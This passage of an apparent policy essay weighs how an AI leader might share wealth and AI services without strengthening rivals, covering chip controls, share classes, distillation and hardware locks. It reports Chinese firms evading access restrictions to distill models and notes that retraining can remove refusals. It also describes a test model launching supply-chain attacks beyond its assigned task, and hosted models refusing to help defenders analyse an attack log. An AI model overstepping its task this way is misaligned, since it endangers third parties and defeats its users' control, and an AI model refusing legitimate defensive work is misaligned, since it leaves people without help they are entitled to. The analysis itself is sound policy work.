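Software erodes the barrier faster. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Suppose controls leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the rival learns every new method as soon as the leader does. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the rival can match the leader's present ability in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold, the rival needs about seven months. The leader will have advanced by then, so the rival remains behind even as it becomes more capable. Barnett expects control through chips to become infeasible at some point if methods keep improving, for instance once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model, but gives no date.

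The measured gap is consistent with a barrier that delays rivals more than it stops them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best models with published weights were four to eight months behind the best private ones.

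| Source | What it measures | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Time for a new chipmaking process to mature | Decades, historically |
| Reuters | China's target for chips from its own printing machine | 2028, or 2030 more realistically |
| Epoch AI | Average lag of Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Lag of models with published weights | 4 to 8 months |

These gaps come from tests of ability, and a company that trains on the test or on a rival's answers can look closer to the leader than it is. The gaps also leave out scale. A rival that matches the leader's best model seven months later but has a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies, and a contest for dominance may depend on how many AI workers each side can run. That would make the chip barrier more important than the seven-month lag suggests, and money more dangerous once the barrier fell.

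Money can also buy engineers, and export controls barely restrict their movement. Barnett observes that only a small number of researchers can advance the frontier, which would make it hard for a government to recruit top people into a secret programme without anyone noticing. A rival that doesn't mind being noticed can offer them higher pay. China also trains many of its own researchers, so a shortage of money or people is unlikely to hold it back.

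### Paying people instead of governments

The leader could also pay citizens directly instead of paying their government. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. An international version might send an equal amount to every adult in Kenya, perhaps through their phones. Households would spend the money on things like food, school uniforms and roofs, and little of it would go towards data centres.

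Some of the money still reaches the government. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an experiment covering 653 villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger et al., 2022) found that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, because shopkeepers and workers spent what they earned from the recipients. This was very good for the villages, but it also means a government can tax more than the gift itself.

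Suppose a gift of 10 to households raises national income by 25, and the government collects 15 per cent of that, or 3.75. If it spends a quarter of the money on arms, convertibility is about 0.09. A payment of 10 directly to the government had a convertibility of 0.25, before counting any growth from the government's own spending. Paying households is therefore safer, though the government could narrow the difference by cutting its own welfare payments. If it had been paying the same households 4 a year and stopped, it would have another 4 to spend, and convertibility would rise to about 0.19.

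When the leader pays families abroad in dollars, their government may still decide what the country imports with the money. In a country with strict currency controls, a family can't spend dollars in the local market, so it exchanges them at a bank for local money. The government can then buy the dollars and use them to import machinery, while the family buys food that local farmers would otherwise have sold to someone else. This matters a good deal for a government that is short of foreign currency, and much less for China, whose reserves exceed $3 trillion.

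An autocratic rival might not allow the payments, because a foreign power would be giving its citizens money every month and it might fear that they would become grateful to that power. If the rival did allow the payments, it could tax them as heavily as it liked. Payments to individuals are therefore most useful for countries that the AI leader has little reason to fear.

### Shares that pay but don't vote

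Rich rivals may prefer to own part of the AI project that worries them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies, open to investors worldwide, should develop artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do). Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them or tax them punitively. Bostrom says that today's situation already resembles this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or in the makers of AI chips, and that the world could move closer to this model without building new institutions.

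In his main example, a single American company has three classes of share. All shares earn the same profit, but each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that sign up to rules for responsible AI, and some Class C shares would go to founders or other key people. Even strategic rivals of the United States could invest, perhaps up to a high limit, such as 20 per cent of the company per country.

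The share classes can separate income from control almost completely. Suppose the company has 100 shares, of which 80 are Class A with one vote each, 15 are Class B with 10 votes each and 5 are Class C with 1,000 votes each. If China owned 20 of the Class A shares, it would receive 20 per cent of the profits but have about 0.4 per cent of the 5,230 votes.

Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, so he doesn't want to take the separation that far. He thinks a say in the company's decisions would help make rivals less hostile. He also suggests spreading data centres across several countries, or giving foreign governments cryptographic keys that would let a large enough group of them shut down the company's computers if the Americans tried to seize it. These measures deliberately share power, but a leader that wanted to share only wealth could adopt just the Class A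 shares.

Unlike a rival that is given shares, one that buys them at a fair price gains no money on average. It does gain insurance, because the shares pay most if the American company succeeds, which is the outcome the rival fears. Bostrom hopes this would make rivals less desperate to win the race, but he accepts that at present it would not make them give up their own programmes. He also accepts that they might carry on even if they trusted the United States to respect their property, because Washington could still refuse to sell them its best AI.

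A poor country gets much less from share ownership because it has little money to invest. Bostrom concedes that people in low-income countries would each have very little influence. He finds his plan somewhat less unequal than a US government project owned only by Americans, though both are extremely unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the US project at about 0.96 and global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. To share wealth with Kenya this way, the leader would have to give Kenya the shares.

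The payments could become very large. In the earlier model, the leader's output after rapid growth was 1,000, its power was 200 and its rival's power was 2. Suppose the company's yearly profits are 100 and the rival receives 20 a year from a 20 per cent stake. At the convertibility of cash, 0.25, the rival gains 5 units of power each year. The security cost is small after one year, at 0.072, but reaches 0.589 after ten, which is more than the security cost of the fully convertible gift before the growth. If controls on chips and weapons held convertibility at 0.025, the security cost after ten years would be only 0.072. Removing the rival's votes therefore protects the company, but the leader's safety still depends on what the rival can buy with the dividends.

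### Objections to Bostrom's plan

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts criticism of the plan into three groups. Some critics say it won't work because it relies on governments respecting property, which China's often doesn't and America's might not with so much at stake. Bostrom answers that this is an objection to the plan's chances, not its merits, and that investors who keep buying American bonds evidently trust the United States to pay. I find the second point weak, because a government that repays its bonds so that it can borrow again may behave differently once AI has made it rich enough not to need lenders.

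Other critics say the plan would do little to reduce the danger from AI systems beyond human control or from people who misuse AI. Bostrom replies that governments could add safety rules to it. A third group objects to the plan's side effects. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, argues that it would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks that taking away money people earned under the existing rules would set a bad precedent, though he would accept higher taxes on enormous fortunes if the rates stayed well below 100 per cent.

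Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that corporate governance was not designed or tested to control political power. If a company became as powerful as a government, its chief executive might outmanoeuvre the board and the big shareholders, or just ignore them. Votes would then give foreign shareholders less power than Washington fears and less protection than Bostrom hopes.

### How American law separates money from access

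The United States already has a legal test for whether an investor wants only a financial return. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. Until 2018 it could act only when a foreign investor gained control. Officials worried that Chinese investors were learning about sensitive technology by buying small stakes in Silicon Valley start-ups, and in August 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA).

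FIRRMA extended the committee's reach to some stakes that give no control, in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A minority stake in such a company comes under review if it gives the investor any of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, the right to attend its meetings as an observer, or the right to nominate a member
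- a part in important decisions about the technology, other than by voting shares

Information about the company's financial performance doesn't count as technical information. The act also exempts most foreign investment made through a fund, provided that Americans run the fund and the foreign investor neither controls it nor has access to the company's technical secrets.

This is close to the distinction a leader would need to share the profits of AI. A foreign state could own Class A shares in Bostrom's company, vote them at the annual meeting and collect dividends without falling under the new rule, as long as it had no board seat and learned nothing the public didn't know. A stake as large as 20 per cent might still attract the committee's attention, because the committee judges control by the whole arrangement, not by a fixed percentage. Bostrom notes that the government can go further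 with defence contractors, by capping foreign ownership or restricting foreign investors' votes and access to information.

Some AI companies are choosier about investors than the law requires. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its non-voting shares in Anthropic, and a fund owned by Abu Dhabi bought about $500 million worth. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, citing national security. The company evidently believed that even an owner without votes could matter, perhaps because a large investor can offer or withhold money in the next funding round.

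FIRRMA's test also leaves out what an investor will do with the profits. Congress wrote it to stop investors from learning secrets, so it covers only what an investor can find out and decide. That was sensible in 2018, because a minority stake in a start-up would hardly change what China could afford. A fifth of the profits from a company that did much of the world's work would change it considerably.

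### Who can safely be paid?

A country can share wealth without sharing power when the recipient can't buy much power with the money, and that depends more on the recipient than on the form of payment. Kenya, for example, has no advanced chip industry and no programme to build the most capable AI. The money most likely to be diverted would go to ordinary arms, perhaps ten cents of each dollar or less. Those arms wouldn't threaten the United States, though they could threaten Kenya's neighbours. Paying households directly would reduce that share further. The country leading in AI therefore has little reason to withhold money from a country like Kenya for fear of strengthening a rival.

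Sharing wealth with a rich friend that may buy advanced chips is riskier than it looks. If the leader let a Gulf state import as many as it could afford, the state could turn its dividends into data centres as fast as suppliers delivered the chips. The leader would then in effect be sharing compute as well as money. It could still keep the two separate by limiting chip imports, and the state would probably complain less about that than about losing the money.

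China is the hardest case. It has engineers, electricity and a government that can direct banks and companies towards a national goal. It already pays for its own hospitals and pensions, so a gift for either would free the same amount of its own money for other uses. China doesn't have enough of the best chips, and while that lasts, an extra billion dollars makes little difference to its AI. But the money would probably go to Chinese chip factories, which would end the shortage. A payment in 2027 could therefore seem harmless until it added to China's compute in 2030.

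## Can AI services be offered without giving away the model?

A leader that doesn't want its money to pay for Chinese chip factories could share AI services instead. A clinic in Kenya could describe a patient's symptoms to a model in Virginia and get back a likely diagnosis within seconds. This is called hosted access, and it is how most people use advanced AI today.

Hosted access lets an owner offer AI services without sharing the model's weights, but recipients still gain some of the model's abilities through its answers. A recipient can train its own model on those answers or use the service to work on a missile.

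### What does the recipient hold?

The narrowest thing to share is a finished application, such as a program that only reads chest X-rays. If it runs on the leader's computers, the leader sees every image and can switch the program off. If it is small enough to run on a laptop in the clinic, the clinic has a copy permanently, but that copy can only read X-rays.

A general model can take questions on any subject, so the leader has to judge individual requests. It can record them, refuse some, and cap how many each customer sends. Some providers also let customers retrain a hosted model on their own examples. Kenya's health ministry could send several thousand case notes in Swahili, and the provider would train a private version of the model on them. The adjusted weights would stay on the provider's computers. But retraining can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the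 leader would have to check the examples and test the new version.

The ministry might not want to send patients' records abroad. The leader could then install a copy of the model in a Nairobi data centre, on chips that run it only under agreed conditions. The weights would be inside Kenya, and the leader's control would depend on the chips enforcing those conditions. *Open weights* come without this restriction, so anyone can download the model, alter it, strip out its safeguards and pass it on.

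| Form of access | Can the leader see the use? | Can it limit the use? | Can it end the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application, hosted | Yes | Yes, because the program does one thing | Yes |
| Hosted general model | Yes | Partly, by refusing requests and capping their number | Yes |
| Hosted model with retraining | Yes, including the training examples | Partly, and less reliably | Yes |
| Copy on locked hardware abroad | Only what the lock reports | As far as the lock's rules go | Yes, if the lock holds |
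| Open weights | No | No | No |

Some recipients of a model's weights lack the hardware to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. They consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A Kenyan hospital could download Kimi K3 but would not have the chips to run it. A poor recipient may therefore get more from a hosted service than from a free copy, although the service's provider can read what the recipient sends and can cut off access.

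### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a long list of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, on those answers, adjusting its weights a little at a time until its answers resemble the teacher's. The developer does not need access to the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

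The method appeals to developers that are short of compute, because they pay for each answer once and can train on it many times. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters reported the case after reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, in an article that Khaleej Times published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

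A provider would struggle to tell 5,000 questions from ordinary business use, but the campaigns American companies reported in 2026 were much larger. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

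By September Anthropic was reporting larger numbers, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). These came from more than 3,500 accounts, averaging roughly 470 exchanges a day each. Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot, and 12 million in two weeks to DeepSeek.

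These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to make the problem look serious. But three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reached similar conclusions. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

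Outsiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap, and each side has an interest in its answer. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What governments did about it

The American government complained for months before it acted. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a panel of American officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators called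 it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete. Treasury Secretary Bessent then threatened sanctions.

The September advisory leaves most of the work to the companies. It recommends that they look for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

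Secretly degrading answers makes sense against Alibaba, but it would undermine a promise to share, because a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A health ministry that sends thousands of similar questions around the clock looks rather like a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing that its diagnoses had got worse. A leader that wants recipients to trust its service would have to exempt them from degraded answers or tell them when it suspects them.

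The defences seem to be slowing Chinese developers. Z.AI, one of the six companies in the advisory, had planned to release its next large model in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it also loses access to computing power overseas. The sources are anonymous, however, and Z.AI released a smaller model that week which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

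### How much does a copy learn?

Researchers have tested distillation mostly on small models, where they can control the training data. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion parameters on material from three commercial models, Claude, GPT and Gemini. The table shows the percentage of maths problems the open model then solved.

| What the student trained on | Primary-school word problems | Competition problems |
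|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11% |
| Worked solutions from the commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

On easy problems, nearly all of the gain came from seeing the model's reasoning, so a provider that shows customers only conclusions gives a distiller much less to learn from. On hard problems, even the full reasoning added little. But a doctor who can't see the reasoning has more trouble checking the diagnosis.

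A student's size seems to limit what it can learn. In an experiment in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher made several calls to a model for each problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters stayed below the teacher however the researchers changed its training, but one with 4 billion overtook it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers trained students of four sizes to match a teacher and measured how much their scores changed, in percentage points.

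| Student's size (billions of parameters) | Olympiad problems | Coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| 1.7 | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 8 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

The larger student models gained less even though they had plenty of room to improve. The one with 4 billion parameters solved only 48 per cent of the olympiad problems before training.

Student models can also copy the teacher's style of reasoning without its substance. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) describes students that wrote about 2.4 times as much after distillation, on easy and hard problems alike, instead of learning when a problem needed more thought.

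Procedures are much easier to transfer. In *D-Skill* (2026), researchers compared how a strong and a weak model did the same tasks, and wrote up the differences as instructions for the weak one. With no change to its weights, the weak model closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap with the strong model on spreadsheet work, simulated household chores and chess puzzles. The researchers say that instructions can't supply abilities the weak model lacks, such as deeper calculation.

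All of these student models were far smaller than the 3-trillion-parameter model Z.AI planned, so we can't infer much about China from the exact numbers. Still, the results suggest that distillation can teach methods with little compute but can't replace the capacity of a large model, which needs a lot of compute. A leader that controls chips can therefore worry less about what others learn from its hosted models. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

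### Using a model without copying it

An AI service can help an army develop weapons even if the army never obtains the model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two cases from Anthropic's September report. One user in China had Claude draft the specification for a system that decides when to fire at an incoming torpedo, test it against what is publicly known about American naval weapons, and prepare a proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic thinks the user worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer. The other user, whose account had links to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, had Claude write about 16 pieces of software for attacking air defences. At one point the software's default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan.

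Neither user took any model weights. Nobody outside China knows how much time the users saved, since China has capable engineers and models of its own. But Anthropic can't take back a specification or a program by closing the account.

Chinese AI companies also used Claude to work on AI itself. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae both report that Alibaba used it to develop its internal training infrastructure and to study model design. The American agencies found that MiniMax used it for internal software development. For a leader, this is the worst way a rival can use the service, because it helps the rival stop needing it.

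A leader could try to refuse all military work. Suppose its service does the work of 1,000 engineers for a recipient that, if free to choose, would put a quarter of that work into weapons. Convertibility is then 0.25, the same as for cash in the earlier example. Now suppose the leader blocks every military request, and the service takes over civilian projects that had employed 400 of the recipient's own engineers. The recipient moves a quarter of them to weapons. The gift has therefore added 100 engineers to weapons work, so convertibility is 0.1, as it was for the medicines. Refusing dangerous requests reduces convertibility but can't bring it to zero, because skilled workers, like money, can be moved to other uses.

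The leader can take back labour more easily than money, though. If it ends the service, the recipient has to move its hundred engineers back to the civilian projects or let those projects fail, but the recipient would keep whatever it had bought with cash.

Ending the service also hurts the recipient more if it has only consulted the model and never trained on its answers. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weaker model could ask a stronger one for help during training and was then tested alone. The weaker model completed 59.8 per cent of its tasks when its training included distillation of what it had learned by asking, and 47.5 per cent without that step. A model that never asked for help, but distilled its own earlier successes, completed 52.1 per cent. Human engineers may well remember more of what they are told than these models did. Even so,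 a leader that can prevent distillation keeps much of its power to withdraw the benefit.

### Separating by purpose

If a general model can design both drugs and weapons, the leader can share narrower models instead. A model trained only to read X-rays or forecast crop disease is of little use to an army, so the leader could publish its weights without much worry. This works less well near the frontier of science, where a narrow model may be dangerous within its own field. A model that designs proteins for vaccines, for example, may also help design toxins.

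The leader can also offer an older model or limit how fast others can use it. The best open models trail the best private ones by some months, so a hosted model that is a year or more behind would give China little that it couldn't already download. Kenya would still benefit because it wouldn't have to buy the chips to run the model. A cap on the number of requests would not affect a hospital, but it would hinder a laboratory that wanted to run thousands of AI researchers at once.

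Refusals are harder to get right, because an attacker and a defender often ask for the same thing. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models. Its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. Commey recounts how the team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, running on its own machines. A government under attack could also be refused help, much as the United States kept vacuum flasks out of Iraq.

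### Stronger versions for trusted users

A company can sell the public a cautious version of a model and give selected users a more capable one. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber ability. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities, and said it would give more organisations access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

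Anthropic had gone further in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations that maintain widely used software. In June it published a single safety report covering Claude Fable 5, which ordinary customers can buy, and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

An allied government has also used a stronger version of Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other organisations rely on) without being asked, against targets outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

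The result complicates tiered release, which assumes that the danger lies in what users ask for, so a leader can safely give the strong version to users it trusts. If the model sometimes attacks systems that its user never mentioned, a trusted user must also be able to contain it. A leader might trust Britain's institute to do that but hesitate over a small ally that simply wants to protect its power grid.

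Copying is a risk here too. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, then gave up because the defences were too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Fable's defences helped, but a leader's older models need protecting as well. Those defences were also incomplete, since the American agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable to train Kimi K3.

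China, the rival that matters most, is not in any tier. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the distillation campaigns came from people it had already excluded, who got access through resellers. A leader that offered China an official, monitored service might reduce the incentive to use resellers and would see more of what Chinese users wanted. But it would also make it easier to collect the model outputs used for distillation.

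### Locks on the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to put a copy of the model in another country and still control it. Each AI chip would carry a second processor inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it does next. The leader could then let a data centre in Nairobi run a particular model but not retrain it, and require a new licence every month.

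Security components with some of these functions already exist, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that they are good enough. Chip companies rush their products to market, and few buyers can judge how secure a chip is. Software and chip layouts can be checked after the fact, but the science of protecting chips against physical tampering is less mature. A recipient would also worry that the designer had hidden something inside.

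Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways to build trust. States could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice to one another. Or each of two blocs could build its own, and every chip would carry both and lock itself if their outputs differed. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. An international body would also have to supervise the factories, track the chips and keep a register of powerful chips that lacked the lock. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, given the political will.

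One of their safeguards shows why keeping weights in is harder than keeping rules in force. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in every thousand. If a cheat had rigged *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Inspecting a random 0.1 per cent of devices gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 rigged devices, and a rival that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would need a large number. But Aarne and Petrie observe that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and the chance that the sample would include it is 0.1 per cent. Other layers of security might still catch it. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can find a hidden data centre later, and the leader can punish whoever built it, but finding a thief doesn't recover stolen model weights.

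The main difference between a service and a copy is that a leader who misjudges a hosted customer loses whatever the customer took before the account was closed, while a leader who misjudges the lock on a copy loses control of the model and all later uses of it. Locked hardware suits models the leader could bear to lose, and for those it gives the recipient more privacy than a hosted service would.

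### Who waits when the weights are withheld?

Publishing the weights would give everyone the model at once and could not be undone. How much that gives away depends on who would have got something similar anyway. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, by building, stealing or distilling one, or by downloading a competitor's. Its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ. Releasing the weights gives a group only the share of the model's usefulness it would still have lacked, which is e^(−λt).

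The table compares what release adds after one year in two of Commey's cases. In the first, skilled adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. The defenders include the hospitals, small companies and volunteers that protect ordinary software. In the second, the defenders are faster.

| Case | Group | λ | Average wait (years) | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
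|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Starting values | Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reversed case | Adversaries | 0.2 | 5 | 18% | 0.82 |
| Reversed case | Defenders | 1.5 | 0.67 | 78% | 0.22 |

With the starting values, keeping the weights private slows the defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. In the reversed case, releasing the weights would help the adversaries nearly four times as much as the defenders.

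Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards built in was best for society in 44 per cent of them. Giving defenders a head start and publishing later was best in 31 per cent, permanent hosted access in 18 per cent, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Hosted access was best in 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones. Nobody has measured the underlying rates.

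A leader would use the model differently, since it cares more about its own security than about the general welfare. If China would find a substitute at the starting rate of 0.95, a release adds 0.39 of the released AI's power to China after one year and only 0.06 after three. Kenya has far fewer substitutes, so it gains almost the full amount if it can find the chips. Open weights therefore seem an excellent way to share AI with countries like Kenya, but Commey points out that unskilled attackers also have few substitutes and gain almost the full amount too.

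The starting rate is also based on the assumption that China is close behind. If the leader were far ahead, nobody else could match its best models, and λ for those could be near zero even for China. Releasing their weights would then add almost all of their power to China's. So the leader gives up little of its advantage by publishing old models, but the further ahead it is, the more it gives up by publishing its best ones.

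If the leader publishes no models, recipients can look elsewhere. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for poorer countries, and Chinese companies publish strong models. The United States also officially supports open models, but its government wants to protect itself against dependence on suppliers. According to Commey, a June 2026 memorandum directs American security agencies to ensure that no supplier can unilaterally disable or materially change the AI systems they rely on. Other governments will probably want at least as much protection.

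### Why not share the best model with the rival?

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) would give up trying to separate benefits from power and share the models themselves. A model is a file that costs nothing to copy, they argue, so if the United States built a better one and shared it, China could catch up the same day. Neither country would then have to fear coming second, or be tempted to attack the other's data centres before falling too far behind. They consider disarmament much less realistic, because a state that gave up advanced AI would lose the medicines and wealth along with the weapons.

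A promise alone to exchange models wouldn't be credible, since either side could keep its best one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the American and Chinese governments to merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the joint laboratory enough money and talent to stay the best in the world. It would train one base model and tune it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models about equally, because a state with 10,000 times less compute could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

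Free copying spares the leader only the loss of consumption, which in the earlier model was much smaller than the loss of security when the gift was fully convertible. The loss of security is unchanged. The equal split of compute also involves a real loss, since whoever gives up a chip can't use it.

The plan also depends on neither government using what its researchers learn in the joint laboratory to run a better one in secret. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the joint laboratory stays at the frontier, but they don't explain how each government would check this. The locked chips that Aarne and Petrie describe might help, if they existed.

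The idea is more plausible for near-equals that each fear losing the race than for a state that has already won it. It also would not benefit Kenya unless the two owners decided to share with others. It would require the United States to supply China with compute, or at least to accept China having as much as it has, which is the opposite of current US policy.

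## Did sharing peaceful nuclear technology spread the bomb?

No country has yet shared a dominant AI system, but governments have spent seventy years sharing nuclear technology, which can also both help and destroy. The United States, the Soviet Union and others supplied reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Most of those countries never built a bomb, but a few did, and political scientists still argue about how much the help contributed.

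### Atoms for Peace

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union would not accept its strict monitoring and penalties, and the plan failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical.

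President Eisenhower made a more modest offer in his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It never became the large uranium store that Eisenhower described, but it helps poorer members with nuclear projects and runs *safeguards*, the inspections and bookkeeping that check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* argues that civil nuclear cooperation requires safeguards, and that the only acceptable substitute would be international ownership.

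The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Stafford and Trager later modelled this kind of bargain as a way to stop a dangerous race.

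Article IV does not list the technologies it covers. Many governments read it as including the plants that make reactor fuel, and those plants can also make material for bombs.

### The same machines make both fuels

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 4 per cent, and bomb designers want about 90. *Enrichment* raises the proportion, usually with centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at about the speed of sound.

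Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Making P kilograms of enriched uranium from F kilograms of feed, with W kilograms left over, takes

P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

units, where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that batch and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). The table applies this to one kilogram of bomb uranium. It assumes that the first step leaves waste at 0.3 per cent and that the second leaves uranium at the natural level.

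| Step | Uranium in | Uranium out | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to reactor fuel (4%) | 244 kg | 27 kg | 143 units |
| Reactor fuel to bomb uranium (90%) | 27 kg | 1 kg | 50 units |

A country that has enriched uranium for its reactors has already done about three-quarters of the work of making bomb-grade uranium, and it can do the rest with the same centrifuges.

Reactors also produce a second bomb material, plutonium. It forms from some of the uranium in the fuel as the fuel burns, and stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until someone dissolves the used fuel and extracts it, which is called *reprocessing*. Some countries reprocess fuel to recycle the plutonium in their reactors, but making a plutonium bomb requires the same step. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a small nuclear energy programme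 can rarely justify an enrichment or reprocessing plant on economic grounds, so a country with two reactors that asks for such a plant attracts suspicion.

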